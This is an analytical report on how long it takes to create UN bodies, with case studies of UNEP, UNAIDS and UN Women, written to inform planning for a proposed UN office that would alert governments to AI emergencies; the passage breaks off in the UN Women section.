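# How long it takes to create a UN body, and what that means for a UN AI alerting office

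## How a UN body is created and how to time it

The United Nations system has more than 140 separate entities, according to a briefing on reform that the UN (2025) gave its member states. Governments created most of them to take charge of a problem, such as refugees, AIDS, the environment or, recently, artificial intelligence. How long it takes to create one depends on when you start counting. UN Women, the UN's body for gender equality, opened in January 2011, more than four years after an official panel proposed it and six months after the General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote, passed its founding resolution.

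Both figures are correct. But a UN office to warn governments about AI emergencies is still only an idea, so anyone planning it should start from the longer figure and treat the six months as the time it might take once governments have agreed.

### Three legal routes

The simplest way to create a UN body is to set up an office in the Secretariat, the staff who work under the Secretary-General. Such an office has no member states and no treaty of its own. The Secretary-General can start one without new money from the General Assembly if donors fund it. For example, the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy received $5.3 million in voluntary contributions (money that governments or foundations choose to give) between January 2021 and November 2024, according to ACABQ's *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024). ACABQ is the Advisory Committee on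 Administrative and Budgetary Questions, a small expert committee that vets spending for the Assembly. The European Union and one American foundation gave more than three fifths of that sum, which shows how vulnerable such an office is to losing a donor. The Secretary-General needs the Assembly's approval for permanent posts on the regular budget, which is funded by mandatory contributions from all UN members.

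The Assembly can also create a body by resolution. Its *Rules of procedure* repeat the UN Charter provision that lets it establish the subsidiary organs it "deems necessary" for its work. The Assembly created the Human Rights Council this way, according to the UN's *Subsidiary organs of the General Assembly*. Other UN organs, such as the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), can create bodies too. The resolution takes effect when the Assembly adopts it, without ratification by any parliament, and states that voted against it still owe their share of the regular budget. Before a subsidiary body can start work, it needs money, a head and usually a governing board of member states. This route overlaps with the first, since a Secretariat office may also rest on an Assembly resolution.

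Creating a treaty body takes more steps. Governments negotiate a founding agreement, sign it and then ratify it, which in many countries requires a vote in parliament. The treaty becomes binding, or "enters into force", once a set number of states have ratified it. Until then the organization legally has no members and no state owes it dues, so the signatories often put a preparatory commission in charge. This is one kind of interim arrangement, in which existing staff or services do a new body's job until it is ready. The founders have to wait, but they can go ahead without states that do not want to join.

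### The resolution route, step by step

Creating a UN body starts with a proposal, which for most of the UN's history could take almost any form. On 31 March 2026, in *Mandate creation, implementation and review for an efficient and effective United Nations*, the General Assembly agreed that anyone proposing a new mandate shall supply a short concept note giving the rationale, an indication of the cost, the part of the UN that would lead the work, and a timeline. The Assembly set no penalty for leaving the note out. In October 2026, in the FCDO's *The UK will press for practical reforms that improve the UN's effectiveness*, the UK's ambassador to the Assembly asked that new proposals come with early cost figures. It is hard to tell whether the note will slow proposals down or save time later, because no UN body founded before April 2026 needed one.

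Negotiation comes next and has no fixed length. For a large text, the Assembly's president appoints two diplomats as co-facilitators, who circulate a first draft and revise it in informal meetings. They can ask the Secretariat whether a paragraph would cost money, but at this stage they get at most a rough idea of the amount.

The Assembly then adopts the text by consensus or by a vote, in which no state has a veto. The resolution of March 2026 passed by 168 votes to 4, as UN India reported. Sponsors still spend months seeking consensus, partly because states that lose the vote can later contest the funding. In December 2024, Russia asked the Fifth Committee, the Assembly's budget committee, to withhold funds from nine Human Rights Council resolutions that it called politically motivated. The request failed by 79 votes to 15, with 52 abstentions, according to the UN's *Fifth Committee Approves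 $3.72 Billion Budget for 2025*, but it worried the European Union's delegate enough to complain about "selectively defunding" mandates.

Under Rule 153, in the Assembly's *Administrative and Budgetary Committee (Fifth Committee)*, a committee cannot recommend a resolution that involves spending until the Secretary-General has supplied an estimate. The Assembly cannot vote on the resolution until the Fifth Committee has had a chance to state its effect on the budget. The UN's *Documents relating to programme budget implications* describes a parallel ECOSOC rule on estimates.

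The UN's *Overview of Programme Budget Implications process for the Main Committees* (2022) explains that the budget division checks a draft for a binding verb, such as "requests" or "decides", and a new activity. A draft that "requests a new report" therefore has a cost, but one that "invites a new report" does not. The listed triggers include asking the Secretary-General to establish a dedicated new capacity, which is more or less how one would found an office. Adding the words "within existing resources" does not by itself remove the cost. The UN Secretariat wrote a formal statement and asked for an additional appropriation even for a 2024 draft resolution that would have cost only $51,900.

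The division has at least 48 hours to respond once it has the final draft, and its answer takes one of two forms:

- It issues a short oral statement if the money falls in a future budget period and the Secretary-General has not yet published the draft budget for that period. The Assembly can then adopt the resolution first and settle the money later.
- It issues a full cost report if the body needs money in the current period, or in a future one whose draft budget is already out. ACABQ and the Fifth Committee then consider the report before the Assembly adopts the resolution.

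The Assembly adopted first and paid later in 2024, when it provided for the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies in an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broad package of commitments. The budget papers make the sequence unusually easy to follow:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 20 September 2024 | The Assembly's president submits the draft Pact |
| 21 September | The Secretariat circulates an oral statement listing 16 paragraphs that would need money |
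| 22 September | The Assembly adopts the Pact |
| 8 November | The Secretary-General issues a costed request |
| 16 December | ACABQ issues its report |
| 24 December | The Fifth Committee and the Assembly approve the money |
| 1 January 2025 | New posts take effect |

Getting from resolution to budget took 101 days, and the schedule was tight. The UN's *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024), the costed request, came out almost seven weeks after the vote. The US delegate regretted that the request reached the Fifth Committee so late in the session, the UN reported, and delegates made an exception by agreeing to work from an English-only version of ACABQ's report.

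Moving quickly also made it harder to get new posts approved. The Secretary-General asked for ten new posts for the digital office, and asked to move six of the envoy's office's posts from voluntary funding to the regular budget. ACABQ supported moving the six but recommended against all ten new posts "at this stage", partly because it thought nobody had yet mapped how the office would fit with the UN's other digital bodies. The Fifth Committee followed its advice and approved $2.9 million of the $8.5 million requested for the Pact as a whole. The committee also created seven new posts, but under ACABQ's plan those were for the department for political affairs.

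### Why December matters

The regular budget follows the calendar year, according to IISD, an institute that reports on UN meetings. The Fifth Committee settles it in the last weeks before the year begins. Its main session in 2025 ran from 6 October to 30 December, according to the UN. A founding resolution that passes in September is just in time for that session, and the new body can have posts on 1 January. If the resolution passes in late January instead, its sponsors can ask for extra money during the year, since the Fifth Committee meets again from March, but they then need a full cost report and a charge against the contingency fund, a limited reserve for new decisions. Otherwise they wait until the following December, so a delay of a few weeks in the negotiations can set the body back by most of a year.

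Voluntary contributions can bridge the gap, if a donor turns up.

### A head, a staff and cash

The Secretary-General chooses the head of a Secretariat office, and the member states of a treaty body choose theirs. Recruiting everyone else takes longer. Under a UN operations manual (*staffing timelines*, May 2023), heads of entities are accountable for meeting a target average of 120 days to complete fixed-term selections. But the UN system's Joint Inspection Unit's *Review of Staff Recruitment Policies and Practices* (2026) found recurring bottlenecks and long timelines. Budget officials assumed that the digital office's ten new posts would have a 50 per cent vacancy rate in the first year.

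The UN may lack the cash to fund even an approved budget. By December 2025 member states owed it $1.586 billion in dues, IISD reported, and the 2026 budget abolished 2,900 positions. In July 2026 the UN's controller warned that regular-budget cash would run out by the end of August unless more dues arrived, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026). In October the Secretary-General asked for a slightly smaller budget for 2027, according to allAfrica's *'Need for UN Has Never Been Greater,' UN Chief Says*. A new office would be hiring while the rest of the Secretariat shrinks, which may make experienced staff easier to find internally but makes new posts much harder to defend in the Fifth Committee.

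### Four dates and three intervals

To compare bodies with such different histories, one has to time them all by the same events. Four dates are enough:

- The proposal date is the day a government, an official panel or the Secretary-General first formally proposed the body in question.
- The mandate date is the day the competent authority decided to create it. For a treaty body, that is the day governments signed the founding text.
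- The opening date is the first day the body formally existed with a head or secretariat of its own.
- The working date is the day it first did the job it exists to do. That job differs from body to body, so each case needs its own test.

Agreement time runs from the proposal date to the mandate date, set-up time from the mandate date to the opening date, and build-up time from the opening date to the working date. All three are measured in months.

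Suppose the UN creates an office to warn airlines about volcanic ash. A panel proposes it on 1 March 2030, the Assembly passes the founding resolution on 1 October 2031, the head starts work on 1 January 2032, and the office issues its first ash warning on 1 December 2032. Agreement time is 19 months, set-up time is 3 months and build-up time is 11 months. A diplomat could truthfully say that the UN created the office in 3 months, counting from the resolution to the head's first day, but airlines waited 33 months from the proposal to the first warning.

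The delays in these periods have different causes. Agreement time depends mostly on politics, so more staff or money will not shorten it much. Build-up time depends on recruitment, equipment and practice. Set-up time depends on both political and practical factors, and the budget procedure can distort it. The months of budget work count as set-up time when the Assembly approves a body before funding it, as in 2024, but as agreement time when a full cost report has to come first. A difference of two or three months between two bodies' set-up times may therefore reflect only when the budget work was done.

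A hypothetical AI alerting office would receive reports of serious AI incidents. Its staff would check whether each report was true and how severe the incident was. If they found an AI emergency, meaning an AI-related event that could cause serious harm across borders within hours or days, they would warn governments, day or night.

An office with a director and a day staff would have opened, but it would not be working in this sense until someone was also there to answer at night.

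### Where the method is weak

Comparisons of how long governments take to agree on a UN body leave out failed proposals, because those have no mandate date. Governments have at times wanted a full UN environment organization, for instance, but never founded one. This selection problem makes the record look more encouraging than it should. If four of ten proposals become bodies, after three years on average, the three-year figure describes only those four and doesn't measure how likely the next proposal is to succeed. Correcting for this would take a list of failed proposals. The UN's online registry of mandates doesn't provide one, because it compiles the documents cited to justify existing programmes.

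The proposal date is also partly a choice. Ideas for a body usually circulate for years before anyone formally proposes one, and early versions may differ considerably from what governments finally create. For example, the Secretary-General announced plans for a technology envoy in 2018, well before anyone drafted the text that led to the digital office, and it is debatable whether the first was a proposal for the second. Counting only formal proposals for the body in question keeps the start date checkable but leaves out the earlier years of discussion, so agreement times are on the short side. Moving the proposal date can change them by years. Set-up and build-up times are more reliable because they do not depend on that date.

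## The UN Environment Programme, 1968–1973

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) coordinates the UN's environmental work from Nairobi. How long UNEP took to create depends heavily on which date is counted as the proposal. Sweden proposed a UN conference on the environment in May 1968, and the General Assembly created UNEP 55 months later. But Sweden had not asked for a new body. The earliest formal text on creating one seems to be an American draft of March 1972, nine months before the Assembly's decision.

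| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 20 May 1968 | Sweden proposes a UN conference on the environment |
| 3 December 1968 | The Assembly decides to hold it in 1972 |
| 15 December 1969 | The Assembly creates a preparatory committee |
| March 1970 to March 1972 | The committee holds four sessions |
| 5–16 June 1972 | Governments meet in Stockholm and recommend a new environment body |
| 15 December 1972 | The Assembly passes resolution 2997, which creates UNEP, and elects its council and head |
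| 1 January 1973 | The Environment Fund starts |
| June 1973 | UNEP's Governing Council first meets, in Geneva |
| October 1973 | The headquarters opens in Nairobi |

The dates up to the Stockholm conference come from *Déclaration de Stockholm* (2012), a short procedural history in French from the United Nations Audiovisual Library of International Law.

In 1968 the UN General Assembly wanted publicity for environmental problems and a common approach to them. It adopted *Problems of the human environment* (1968) without a vote. The stated purpose in the draft, which 55 states sponsored, was to "focus the attention of Governments and public opinion" on the issue. In March 1972 the United States submitted a draft resolution on institutions to the preparatory committee's last session, with a statement on how a UN environment fund might be useful. Under the definition, UNEP's agreement time runs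 from that draft and was nine months. But the 55 months also matter to anyone planning a similar body, because governments did most of the work before March 1972.

### Four years of preparation

The preparatory committee did not make institutions a main subject until March 1972. At its first session, in March 1970, it set up working groups on the conference programme, a possible declaration and national reports, according to the United Nations. In 1971 it added groups on marine pollution, soils, monitoring and conservation. The United Nations' *Report of the Preparatory Committee on its Fourth Session* (1972) has 29 paragraphs on institutions and seven on the declaration. Governments had largely agreed on what work to do before they argued about who should do it.

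Maurice Strong, a Canadian businessman who had run his country's foreign aid agency, led the conference secretariat. Governments sent 86 national reports for the conference, and his staff designed projects for a body that did not yet exist. In March 1972, the committee welcomed their plan for a modest referral service, which would put people who needed environmental information in touch with people who had it, though some delegates thought the plan still had technical problems. Strong told the committee that his staff would keep working on the proposals until they were ready to carry out.

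Strong also had to win over developing countries, many of which feared that environmental rules would hold back their industry and wanted extra money and technical help before they would attend. In June 1971 he brought experts together at Founex, near Geneva, to work out how environmental protection could fit with economic development. The declaration that governments adopted in Stockholm a year later attributes most environmental problems in developing countries to under-development (United Nations, 1972). Winning these countries over mattered for the timetable because they held a majority in the Assembly and could have blocked the new body in December 1972.

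Because the date was fixed, governments also dropped what they could not finish. The committee discussed several draft treaties in March 1972, including one on trade in endangered species, and accepted that none of the conservation treaties would be ready for Stockholm. Some delegates thought rushing them could endanger consensus on everything else. Governments signed the endangered-species treaty in March 1973, and it entered into force in July 1975, two and a half years after UNEP was created.

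Problems arose late despite the preparation. Governments had been negotiating the declaration since early 1971, but in Stockholm they reopened it in a new working group, which the United States Delegation said met "night and day" until the final day. The Soviet Union and several of its allies stayed away because the invitation rules excluded East Germany.

The text on institutions passed more easily. The conference had already proposed a Governing Council for the Assembly to establish, as Sohn (1973) described in *The Stockholm Declaration on the Human Environment*. The Assembly then reused much of the conference's language. The opening of its resolution 2997, *Institutional and financial arrangements for international environmental cooperation* (UN General Assembly, 1972), matches the conference's *Resolution on Institutional and Financial Arrangements* (United Nations Conference on the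 Human Environment, 1972) almost word for word. Delegates still had to bargain over seats. The conference had recommended 54 members, and the Assembly settled on 58, with a fixed number for each region.

The resolution passed by 116 votes to none, with 10 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's voting record. The Soviet Union and East Germany, which had not attended the programme's founding conference, won seats on its council the same day.

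The UN spent most of the six months between Stockholm and the resolution taking a nearly finished text through its usual procedure. The Economic and Social Council did not take note of the conference report until 17 October, which left the Assembly's committee about two months. A government with only a general idea in June could hardly expect a founding resolution by December.

### A small programme instead of an agency

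Governments chose to make UNEP a subsidiary body of the General Assembly rather than a specialized agency, which is an autonomous organization with its own treaty, members and budget, like the World Health Organization. Ivanova's *The Untold Story of the World's Leading Environment Institution* describes UNEP as a "nimble, fast, and flexible entity" that would set norms and research policy but leave other organizations to carry out its recommendations.

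A small coordinating programme posed little threat to existing UN agencies, donor governments or developing countries. The agencies had the most to lose from a large new body, because many of them already worked on the environment within their own fields and several organizations were competing to lead on it (Borowy 2019, *Before UNEP*). Donor governments were reluctant to pay for another large organization, and many developing countries did not want a strong environmental regulator.

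To reassure the agencies, the Assembly noted their "sectoral responsibilities" in resolution 2997 and asked for only a "small secretariat" under an Executive Director. He would chair a coordination board within the UN system's existing committee of agency heads. But he could not give the agencies orders, and the Assembly merely invited them to take the measures that joint programmes might require.

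This design required no founding treaty, no separate scale of dues, and no transfer of responsibilities from existing agencies. The endangered-species treaty took 28 months from signature to entry into force, which suggests that a founding treaty could have added two years or more to UNEP's set-up time, although an interim secretariat could have done some work in the meantime.

Opinions differ on whether the saving was worth it. Critics have long called UNEP deficient by design. Ivanova disagrees and argues that it has delivered on much, though not all, of its mandate.

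### Where to put it and who would pay

By the autumn of 1972 governments had not yet chosen a headquarters for UNEP. Many industrial countries preferred Geneva or New York, close to the agencies UNEP was supposed to coordinate. Developing countries wanted the UN to place a headquarters in the developing world for the first time. According to the United Nations record of the debate, Spain had no objection in principle to Geneva or New York but offered to host the secretariat if the Assembly decided to put it elsewhere.

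The Assembly chose Nairobi as UNEP's seat in a separate resolution on the same day as the founding one. The founding resolution, 2997, does not mention location, so governments could in principle have founded UNEP first and kept arguing about its seat. The choice remained contentious for decades, and *UNEP in Global Environmental Governance* (Ivanova 2010) treats location, design and leadership as part of the explanation for UNEP's record.

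Funding was harder to settle separately from the founding text. The Assembly decided that the regular budget would cover the small secretariat and the costs of servicing the council, while a voluntary Environment Fund would pay for programmes such as monitoring and research, as well as its own administration. The United States had suggested a fund of $100 million over five years. Developing countries worried that donors would pay for the environment by cutting other aid, so the Assembly promised "adequate measures" to provide additional money on terms that suited the recipients. The promise set no amount and obliged nobody to pay, which made the text easier to accept but left UNEP's programmes dependent on donors.

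### Opening and starting work

The Assembly elected Strong as Executive Director at the same meeting that created UNEP. The fund and the council's first year both started on 1 January 1973, so that is the sensible opening date. Set-up therefore took about half a month.

This set-up time is misleadingly short because Strong's conference staff were already in place in Geneva and could carry on under a new name, so part of the normal set-up work had happened before the mandate date. Set-up would have taken more than nine months if counted until the Nairobi headquarters opened, but the secretariat did not need that building in order to exist.

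The working date takes more judgement. The Assembly wanted the secretariat to be a "focal point for environmental action and co-ordination", so the fairest test is when UNEP first got governments to agree on a joint programme. The best candidate is 4 February 1975, when Mediterranean governments meeting in Barcelona under UNEP's auspices adopted an action plan against pollution of their sea. This was the first of UNEP's regional seas programmes. Countries with serious quarrels, such as Greece and Turkey, took part, which is reasonable evidence that UNEP was coordinating something governments would not easily have organized themselves. The Governing Council's first session, in June 1973, doesn't meet the test because delegates were still deciding what UNEP should do.

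On these dates, UNEP's record looks like this:

- Agreement time was 9 months, or 55 if one counts from Sweden's letter.
- Set-up time was half a month.
- Build-up time was 25 months.

The build-up time is the most discouraging figure for anyone hoping to create a UN body quickly. UNEP began with an experienced head, a working staff and prepared projects, yet it still needed two years to produce its first regional programme. A warning service would have a different and perhaps politically easier task, but it would have to be much more reliable on its first day.

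### The environment organization that governments never created

UNEP's founders worked in unusually good conditions. An ISSForum review of Ivanova's book suggests that this auspicious start made UNEP, in a sense, a victim of circumstance, because conditions looked different only a few years later. The oil crisis began the same month UNEP's Nairobi headquarters opened.

By the 1990s some governments wanted a stronger body than UNEP. Germany, Brazil, Singapore and South Africa jointly called for a global environment organization in 1997. In September 2003 the French president, Jacques Chirac, proposed to the General Assembly that it turn UNEP into a UN Environment Organization. France and its allies wanted it to be a specialized agency that any state could join, with a firmer claim to funding. Supporters argued that UNEP was too weak to coordinate the many environmental treaties that governments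 had signed since 1972, each with its own meetings and secretariat.

France gathered 46 countries, most of them European or African, in support of a new environmental organization at a conference in Paris in February 2007. The United States, China, Russia and India did not join. American officials preferred to improve UNEP, and some large developing countries suspected that a stronger environmental body would limit their growth. The Assembly's informal consultations on environmental reform, in which two ambassadors sought a compromise, began in 2006 and ended without agreement in early 2009. The argument was still going on in 2010, when Ivanova wrote that UNEP's future had come into "acute political focus".

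At the UN's Rio+20 conference on sustainable development in June 2012, the European Union and many African governments renewed the push for a specialized agency, and the United States and others again resisted. Governments settled for opening UNEP's 58-seat council to all UN members and promising UNEP more money from the UN's regular budget. The General Assembly approved the change on 21 December 2012.

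That final step took six months, the same as in 1972. But by then the larger proposal had been pending for 111 months without producing a mandate. Timing only the successful reform could therefore give a misleading impression of how quickly governments can still remake the UN's environmental institutions.

Agreement on the UN Environment Organization takes at least 111 months and may well never come, so statisticians would call it a censored observation. Averaging it with UNEP's nine months gives at least 60 months. Two cases are far too few for that average to predict anything, but they show how large an error leaving out failed proposals could cause.

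Both proposals had a big June conference as a deadline, so the consequences of failing to agree better explain why only one succeeded. In 1972, failure would have left governments with no central UN body for the environment after four years of preparing for Stockholm. In 2012, they would still have had UNEP, which opponents of a new organization could accept.

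## UNAIDS, 1993–1996

When governments first asked for a joint UN programme on AIDS in 1993, the World Health Organization (WHO) already ran its own AIDS programme. Replacing it with UNAIDS, the Joint United Nations Programme on HIV/AIDS, took 31 months. Governments and UN agencies spent 14 months agreeing to create UNAIDS and 17 months preparing it to open.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1987 | WHO starts its AIDS programme |
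| January 1992 | An external review of the programme comes out |
| 14 May 1993 | The World Health Assembly asks for a study of a joint programme |
| January 1994 | WHO's Executive Board recommends creating one |
| 26 July 1994 | ECOSOC endorses it in resolution 1994/24 |
| December 1994 | The Secretary-General appoints Peter Piot as its head |
| 5 May 1995 | ECOSOC settles the membership of its board |
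| 13–14 July 1995 | The board meets for the first time |
| October 1995 | Six agencies agree on the founding memorandum |
| 1 January 1996 | UNAIDS replaces WHO's programme |

The proposal date is 14 May 1993, when the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states meet, asked WHO to study whether a joint programme was feasible and to develop options (UN Economic and Social Council, *Resolution 1993/51*, 1993). A request for a study is a weak proposal, but this one named the body that governments later created, unlike Sweden's 1968 letter on the environment. Counting from the Executive Board's recommendation instead would shorten the agreement time to six months, and counting from the external review would lengthen it to 30 months.

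The opening date is also debatable. The day UNAIDS took over from WHO fits the definition better than December 1994, when UNAIDS first had a head. It had no board then, and the agencies had not yet agreed on the memorandum that would establish it.

### Why donors wanted to replace WHO's programme

WHO gave governments technical advice and between $100,000 and $400,000 to start national AIDS programmes, according to *HIV/AIDS* (1998), an evaluation by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. WHO also helped countries protect their blood supplies and track the disease.

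By the early 1990s donors and UN officials thought this approach was too medical. There was no vaccine or cure, so slowing the virus depended on things like sexual behaviour and women's inheritance rights, which doctors could do little about. Donors also worried that some governments were relying on WHO's support instead of spending their own money. Other UN agencies had AIDS projects too, and it was unclear which should do what.

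### Fourteen months to agree

Six agencies formed a working group to study the options: WHO, the children's fund UNICEF, the development programme UNDP, the population fund UNFPA, the education and science organization UNESCO, and the World Bank. The group offered three, and in January 1994 WHO's Executive Board chose a large joint programme with a new secretariat. The boards of UNDP, UNESCO, UNFPA and UNICEF then endorsed the choice, and the World Bank supported it.

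The agencies called this the "consensus option", but they had left some of the hardest questions open. UNDP's *HIV and Development* (1994), a report to its board that April, shows that they were still discussing whether the secretariat would do the work itself or mobilize the rest of the UN to do it. They also hadn't settled how to divide staff between the secretariat and the agencies. UNDP planned to recruit its own AIDS officers in developing countries. The working group supported the idea but said it was too early to tell how those posts would fit with the joint programme.

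The UN Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) adopted its resolution on the programme without a vote in July 1994. *Joint and co-sponsored United Nations programme on human immunodeficiency virus/acquired immunodeficiency syndrome* (1994) called for the programme to be fully running by January 1996 and urged the agencies to start at once on anything they already agreed on. It left the composition of the governing board to later talks.

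### A programme with six owners

UNAIDS is a cosponsored programme, meaning several existing agencies own it jointly. Unlike the bodies that later merged into UN Women, the six agencies stayed separate and kept their own AIDS work.

The UN Economic and Social Council's *Coordination Questions* (1996), which reproduces the founding memorandum, describes how control of UNAIDS was divided. A board of 22 governments decided policy and approved the budget. The heads of the six agencies sat on a separate committee that reviewed the budget before the board did, and they could speak at board meetings but not vote. The Secretary-General appointed the executive director, but only on a recommendation that all six agencies supported. Five non-governmental organizations also attended board meetings, which the European Union accepted on the understanding that this would set no precedent for other UN bodies.

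Piot chose, promoted and dismissed the staff, but WHO formally appointed and employed them under its own rules. WHO also kept the programme's money in a separate trust fund and could charge for the services it provided.

This arrangement saved the founders a lot of legal work. An independent organization needs legal personality, the capacity to sign contracts, hold money and employ people in its own name. International organizations usually get this from a founding treaty. WHO already had legal personality, so UNAIDS could hire staff and receive donations through WHO without a treaty of its own.

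But the memorandum took effect only once the heads of all six agencies had signed it, so any one of them could have delayed it. It is far easier to get agreement from six agency heads than from dozens of parliaments, but the agencies had interests to protect. WHO was losing a programme it had run for almost nine years, and Russia argued in July 1995 that WHO should not lose its leading role on health as well. WHO and Piot signed their agreement on administrative services only at the end of 1995. In February 1996, WHO cut its charge for office space by almost half, or more than $1 million, which suggests its first price left some room for bargaining.

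### Seventeen months to open

Governments endorsed UNAIDS first and settled much of its design afterwards, so part of the time counted as set-up was spent reaching agreement. UNEP's set-up took half a month because governments had argued about its design beforehand.

In February 1995 Richard Butler, the Australian ambassador leading the talks on the board, expected ECOSOC to be able to decide by April at the latest, according to the UN Economic and Social Council's *Provisional Summary Record of the 6th Meeting* (1995). ECOSOC decided on 5 May, more than nine months after endorsing the programme. The agencies hoped to finish the memorandum in July but needed until October. Piot had some staff and was already drafting a strategy, but the board did not authorize him to start recruiting in earnest until its first meeting in July, less than six months before the programme opened.

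Butler admitted that the timetable had slipped and attributed the delay to the importance of the subject. On 3 July, with the board due to meet in ten days, ECOSOC waived the rule that gives members 24 hours to read a proposal. The interpreters left partway through the meeting, but delegates continued in English and adopted the resolution (UN Economic and Social Council, *Provisional Summary Record of the 21st Meeting*, 1995).

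The deadline probably helped, since the programme opened on the planned day despite the delays. It may also have prevented an earlier start. UNDP's report gave 1 January 1996 as the proposed date three months before ECOSOC endorsed the programme. A two-year budget period began the same day, so some of the 17 months may have been spent waiting for the next budget. How much is unclear, because the negotiations took up all the time available.

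### What the handover cost

UNAIDS opened on time but without most of its field staff. In mid-April 1996, it had 66 people at work in Geneva, compared with 90 approved posts there and in New York. Only 13 of 45 country advisers had started work, and only one of the 29 advisers who were each to cover several countries had done so.

The memorandum had no clause transferring WHO's AIDS staff to UNAIDS as a group, and selection committees recommended whom to hire. The 1996 report to ECOSOC lists the number of posts UNAIDS filled but not the number of jobs lost at WHO, so it does not show how much experience was lost in the transition.

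Countries that relied on WHO for money faced a harder change, because the new secretariat was meant to coordinate and advise, and would pay for little. James Gustave Speth, who ran UNDP and chaired the agencies' committee, told ECOSOC in July 1995 that WHO's country funding "could not suddenly stop" without endangering what it had achieved. WHO and UNAIDS worked on a transition plan, but some of the paperwork came late. UNDP, which was to pay out money for national AIDS work, signed its agreement with UNAIDS only in April 1996, more than three months after WHO's programme had closed. Agreements with WHO's regional offices, which were to provide technical support, were ready to sign the same month.

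UN spending on AIDS fell by 20.3 per cent in 1994–95, the last two years of WHO's programme, according to GAO. The six agencies spent $337 million in those two years and $332 million in the first two years of UNAIDS. Their total spending on all subjects rose by 6.5 per cent over the same period, so the share spent on AIDS fell, even though one aim of UNAIDS was to raise more money for it. Some donors may have given less because they knew WHO's programme was closing, but it isn't possible to separate that from other causes using the totals.

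UNAIDS existed to get UN agencies to work together on AIDS in each country, which they were supposed to do in "theme groups" of their local representatives. The number of theme groups rose from 35 at the end of 1995 to 90, covering 107 countries, by mid-April 1996. Mid-April is therefore a reasonable working date, which gives a build-up time of three and a half months.

That reading is generous, since a group can exist without doing much. GAO's evaluators visited five countries and found that theme groups had run joint projects in the Dominican Republic but rarely met in Honduras or India. The World Bank had projects in three of the five countries, but its representative had not attended any meetings. In July 1998 GAO concluded that UNAIDS had made limited progress. If build-up lasts until most groups work well, it took more than 30 months.

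The US State Department called GAO's report very negative, and both the department and the UNAIDS secretariat were concerned that two and a half years might be too short to judge UNAIDS fairly. GAO had not criticised UNAIDS for failing to slow the epidemic, and the short time would have been a good defence if it had. It is a weaker defence for agencies that had not yet met. When GAO returned to the subject in 2001, it found better coordination within the UN but thought the work in individual countries still needed strengthening.

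### Did the emergency speed anything up?

Speth told ECOSOC that more than 6,000 people a day were contracting HIV in 1995. At that rate, about 5.8 million people became infected between the World Health Assembly's request and the day UNAIDS opened. Opening UNAIDS sooner would not have prevented most of those infections, and perhaps not many, because its country work began so slowly. Still, nine months of talks about a 22-seat board seems slow when so many people were becoming infected.

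WHO's AIDS programme ran throughout the negotiations, so delay meant a few more months of the old approach, which could seem acceptable if it helped governments get the new one right. This no doubt explains much of the slow pace, but it is a weaker justification. Donors wanted a new programme because they thought WHO's was inadequate, and UN spending on AIDS was falling while they negotiated.

AIDS is also a poor test of whether an emergency can make diplomats act faster. People usually fell ill years after infection, so no single month of delay had visible consequences, and in 1994 UNDP still described the epidemic as "mainly a silent crisis". An AI emergency would cause harm much faster, which might put governments under more pressure afterwards. But an AI alerting office would probably have no older service to do its work while governments negotiated.

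### The proposal to close UNAIDS

The founding memorandum set no end date for UNAIDS, only a review after two years. In 2025 the Secretary-General proposed closing it by the end of 2026 as part of UN80, his UN reform programme. The closure would have come four years earlier than expected, and the deputy head of UNAIDS called the idea "a big shock", according to the National Herald's *Global alarm as UN proposes shutting UNAids by end of 2026*.

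The board had already been planning a slower change. In June 2025 it asked for a review, due by June 2027, to help it decide how to move UNAIDS further into the wider UN system, as an oversight committee of UNAIDS (2025) noted. The board wanted its plans to fit with the UN80 talks, according to UNAIDS's *Terms Of Reference PCB Working Group on the further transition and integration* (2026). In December 2025 Deputy Secretary-General Amina Mohammed told the board that UNAIDS was one of the UN's major successes and that its expertise should now move into other agencies, according to the United Nations' *Deputy Secretary-General, Addressing UNAIDS Programme Coordination Board, Highlights Transition Strategy*.

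On 26 October 2026 the board unanimously rejected closing UNAIDS, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). UNAIDS will keep its mandate but have a smaller secretariat, and its cosponsors, now 11, will take over more of the technical work. The board also approved a budget for 2027, according to Radio Generation's *UNAIDS board rules out shutdown, pledges continued HIV support*. ECOSOC still has to consider the board's decisions, and the costed transition plan is not yet written. The secretariat has already shrunk from 608 staff to 294, and its executive director's term ends in December 2026, according to UA.News' *UNAIDS board rejects winding down programme, backs transformation*.

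WHO's programme lasted almost nine years, and UNAIDS has now lasted almost 31. The HIV emergency has outlasted WHO's programme and may outlast UNAIDS. New infections and deaths are at their lowest in more than 30 years, according to Down To Earth's *HIV funding falls by $1.5 billion, putting 2030 AIDS goal at risk* (2026), but about 40 million people live with HIV. The immediate threat to UNAIDS is a shortage of money, since international funding for HIV fell by 18 per cent in 2025. The Secretary-General had to ask member states to close UNAIDS, but donors could halve its staff without a vote.

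## UN Women, 2006–2011

The UN created UN Women by merging four smaller bodies that worked on gender equality. Governments took almost 44 months to agree on the merger, although few openly opposed it. UN officials then had six months to carry it out.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 9 November 2006 | A panel appointed by the Secretary-General proposes a single body for women |
| April 2007 | The General Assembly debates the panel's report |
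| 15 September 2008 | The Assembly asks for detailed options in resolution 62/277 |
| 14 September 2009 | The Assembly supports the merger in principle in resolution 63/311 |
| 2 July 2010 | The Assembly creates UN Women in resolution 64/289 |
| September 2010 | Michelle Bachelet, a former president of Chile, becomes its head |
| November 2010 | Governments elect its board |
| 1 January 2011 | UN Women opens |
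| June 2011 | Its first strategic plan is due |

The dates after July 2010 come from a timeline by VOA, a US government broadcaster.

In September 2009, 34 months after the proposal, governments strongly supported the merger in the UN General Assembly's *System-wide coherence* (2009). This does not count as a mandate, because they also asked the Secretary-General for a full proposal so that negotiations could start. The negotiations finished almost ten months later.

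1 January 2011 is a better opening date for UN Women than the day of Bachelet's appointment, because UN Women had no board until November 2010 and the General Assembly wanted it "operational by 1 January 2011", according to the Assembly's verbatim record. Counting only until the appointment would shorten the set-up time to about two months.

The working date is less clear, because UN Women inherited projects that never stopped. On its first day, it had no single programme for the work of all four bodies. The strategic plan was supposed to provide one, and using the plan's date as the working date gives a build-up time of about six months.

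### Four bodies and one proposal

The four bodies had different jobs:

- UNIFEM, the UN Development Fund for Women, ran projects in developing countries and relied on UNDP for administration.
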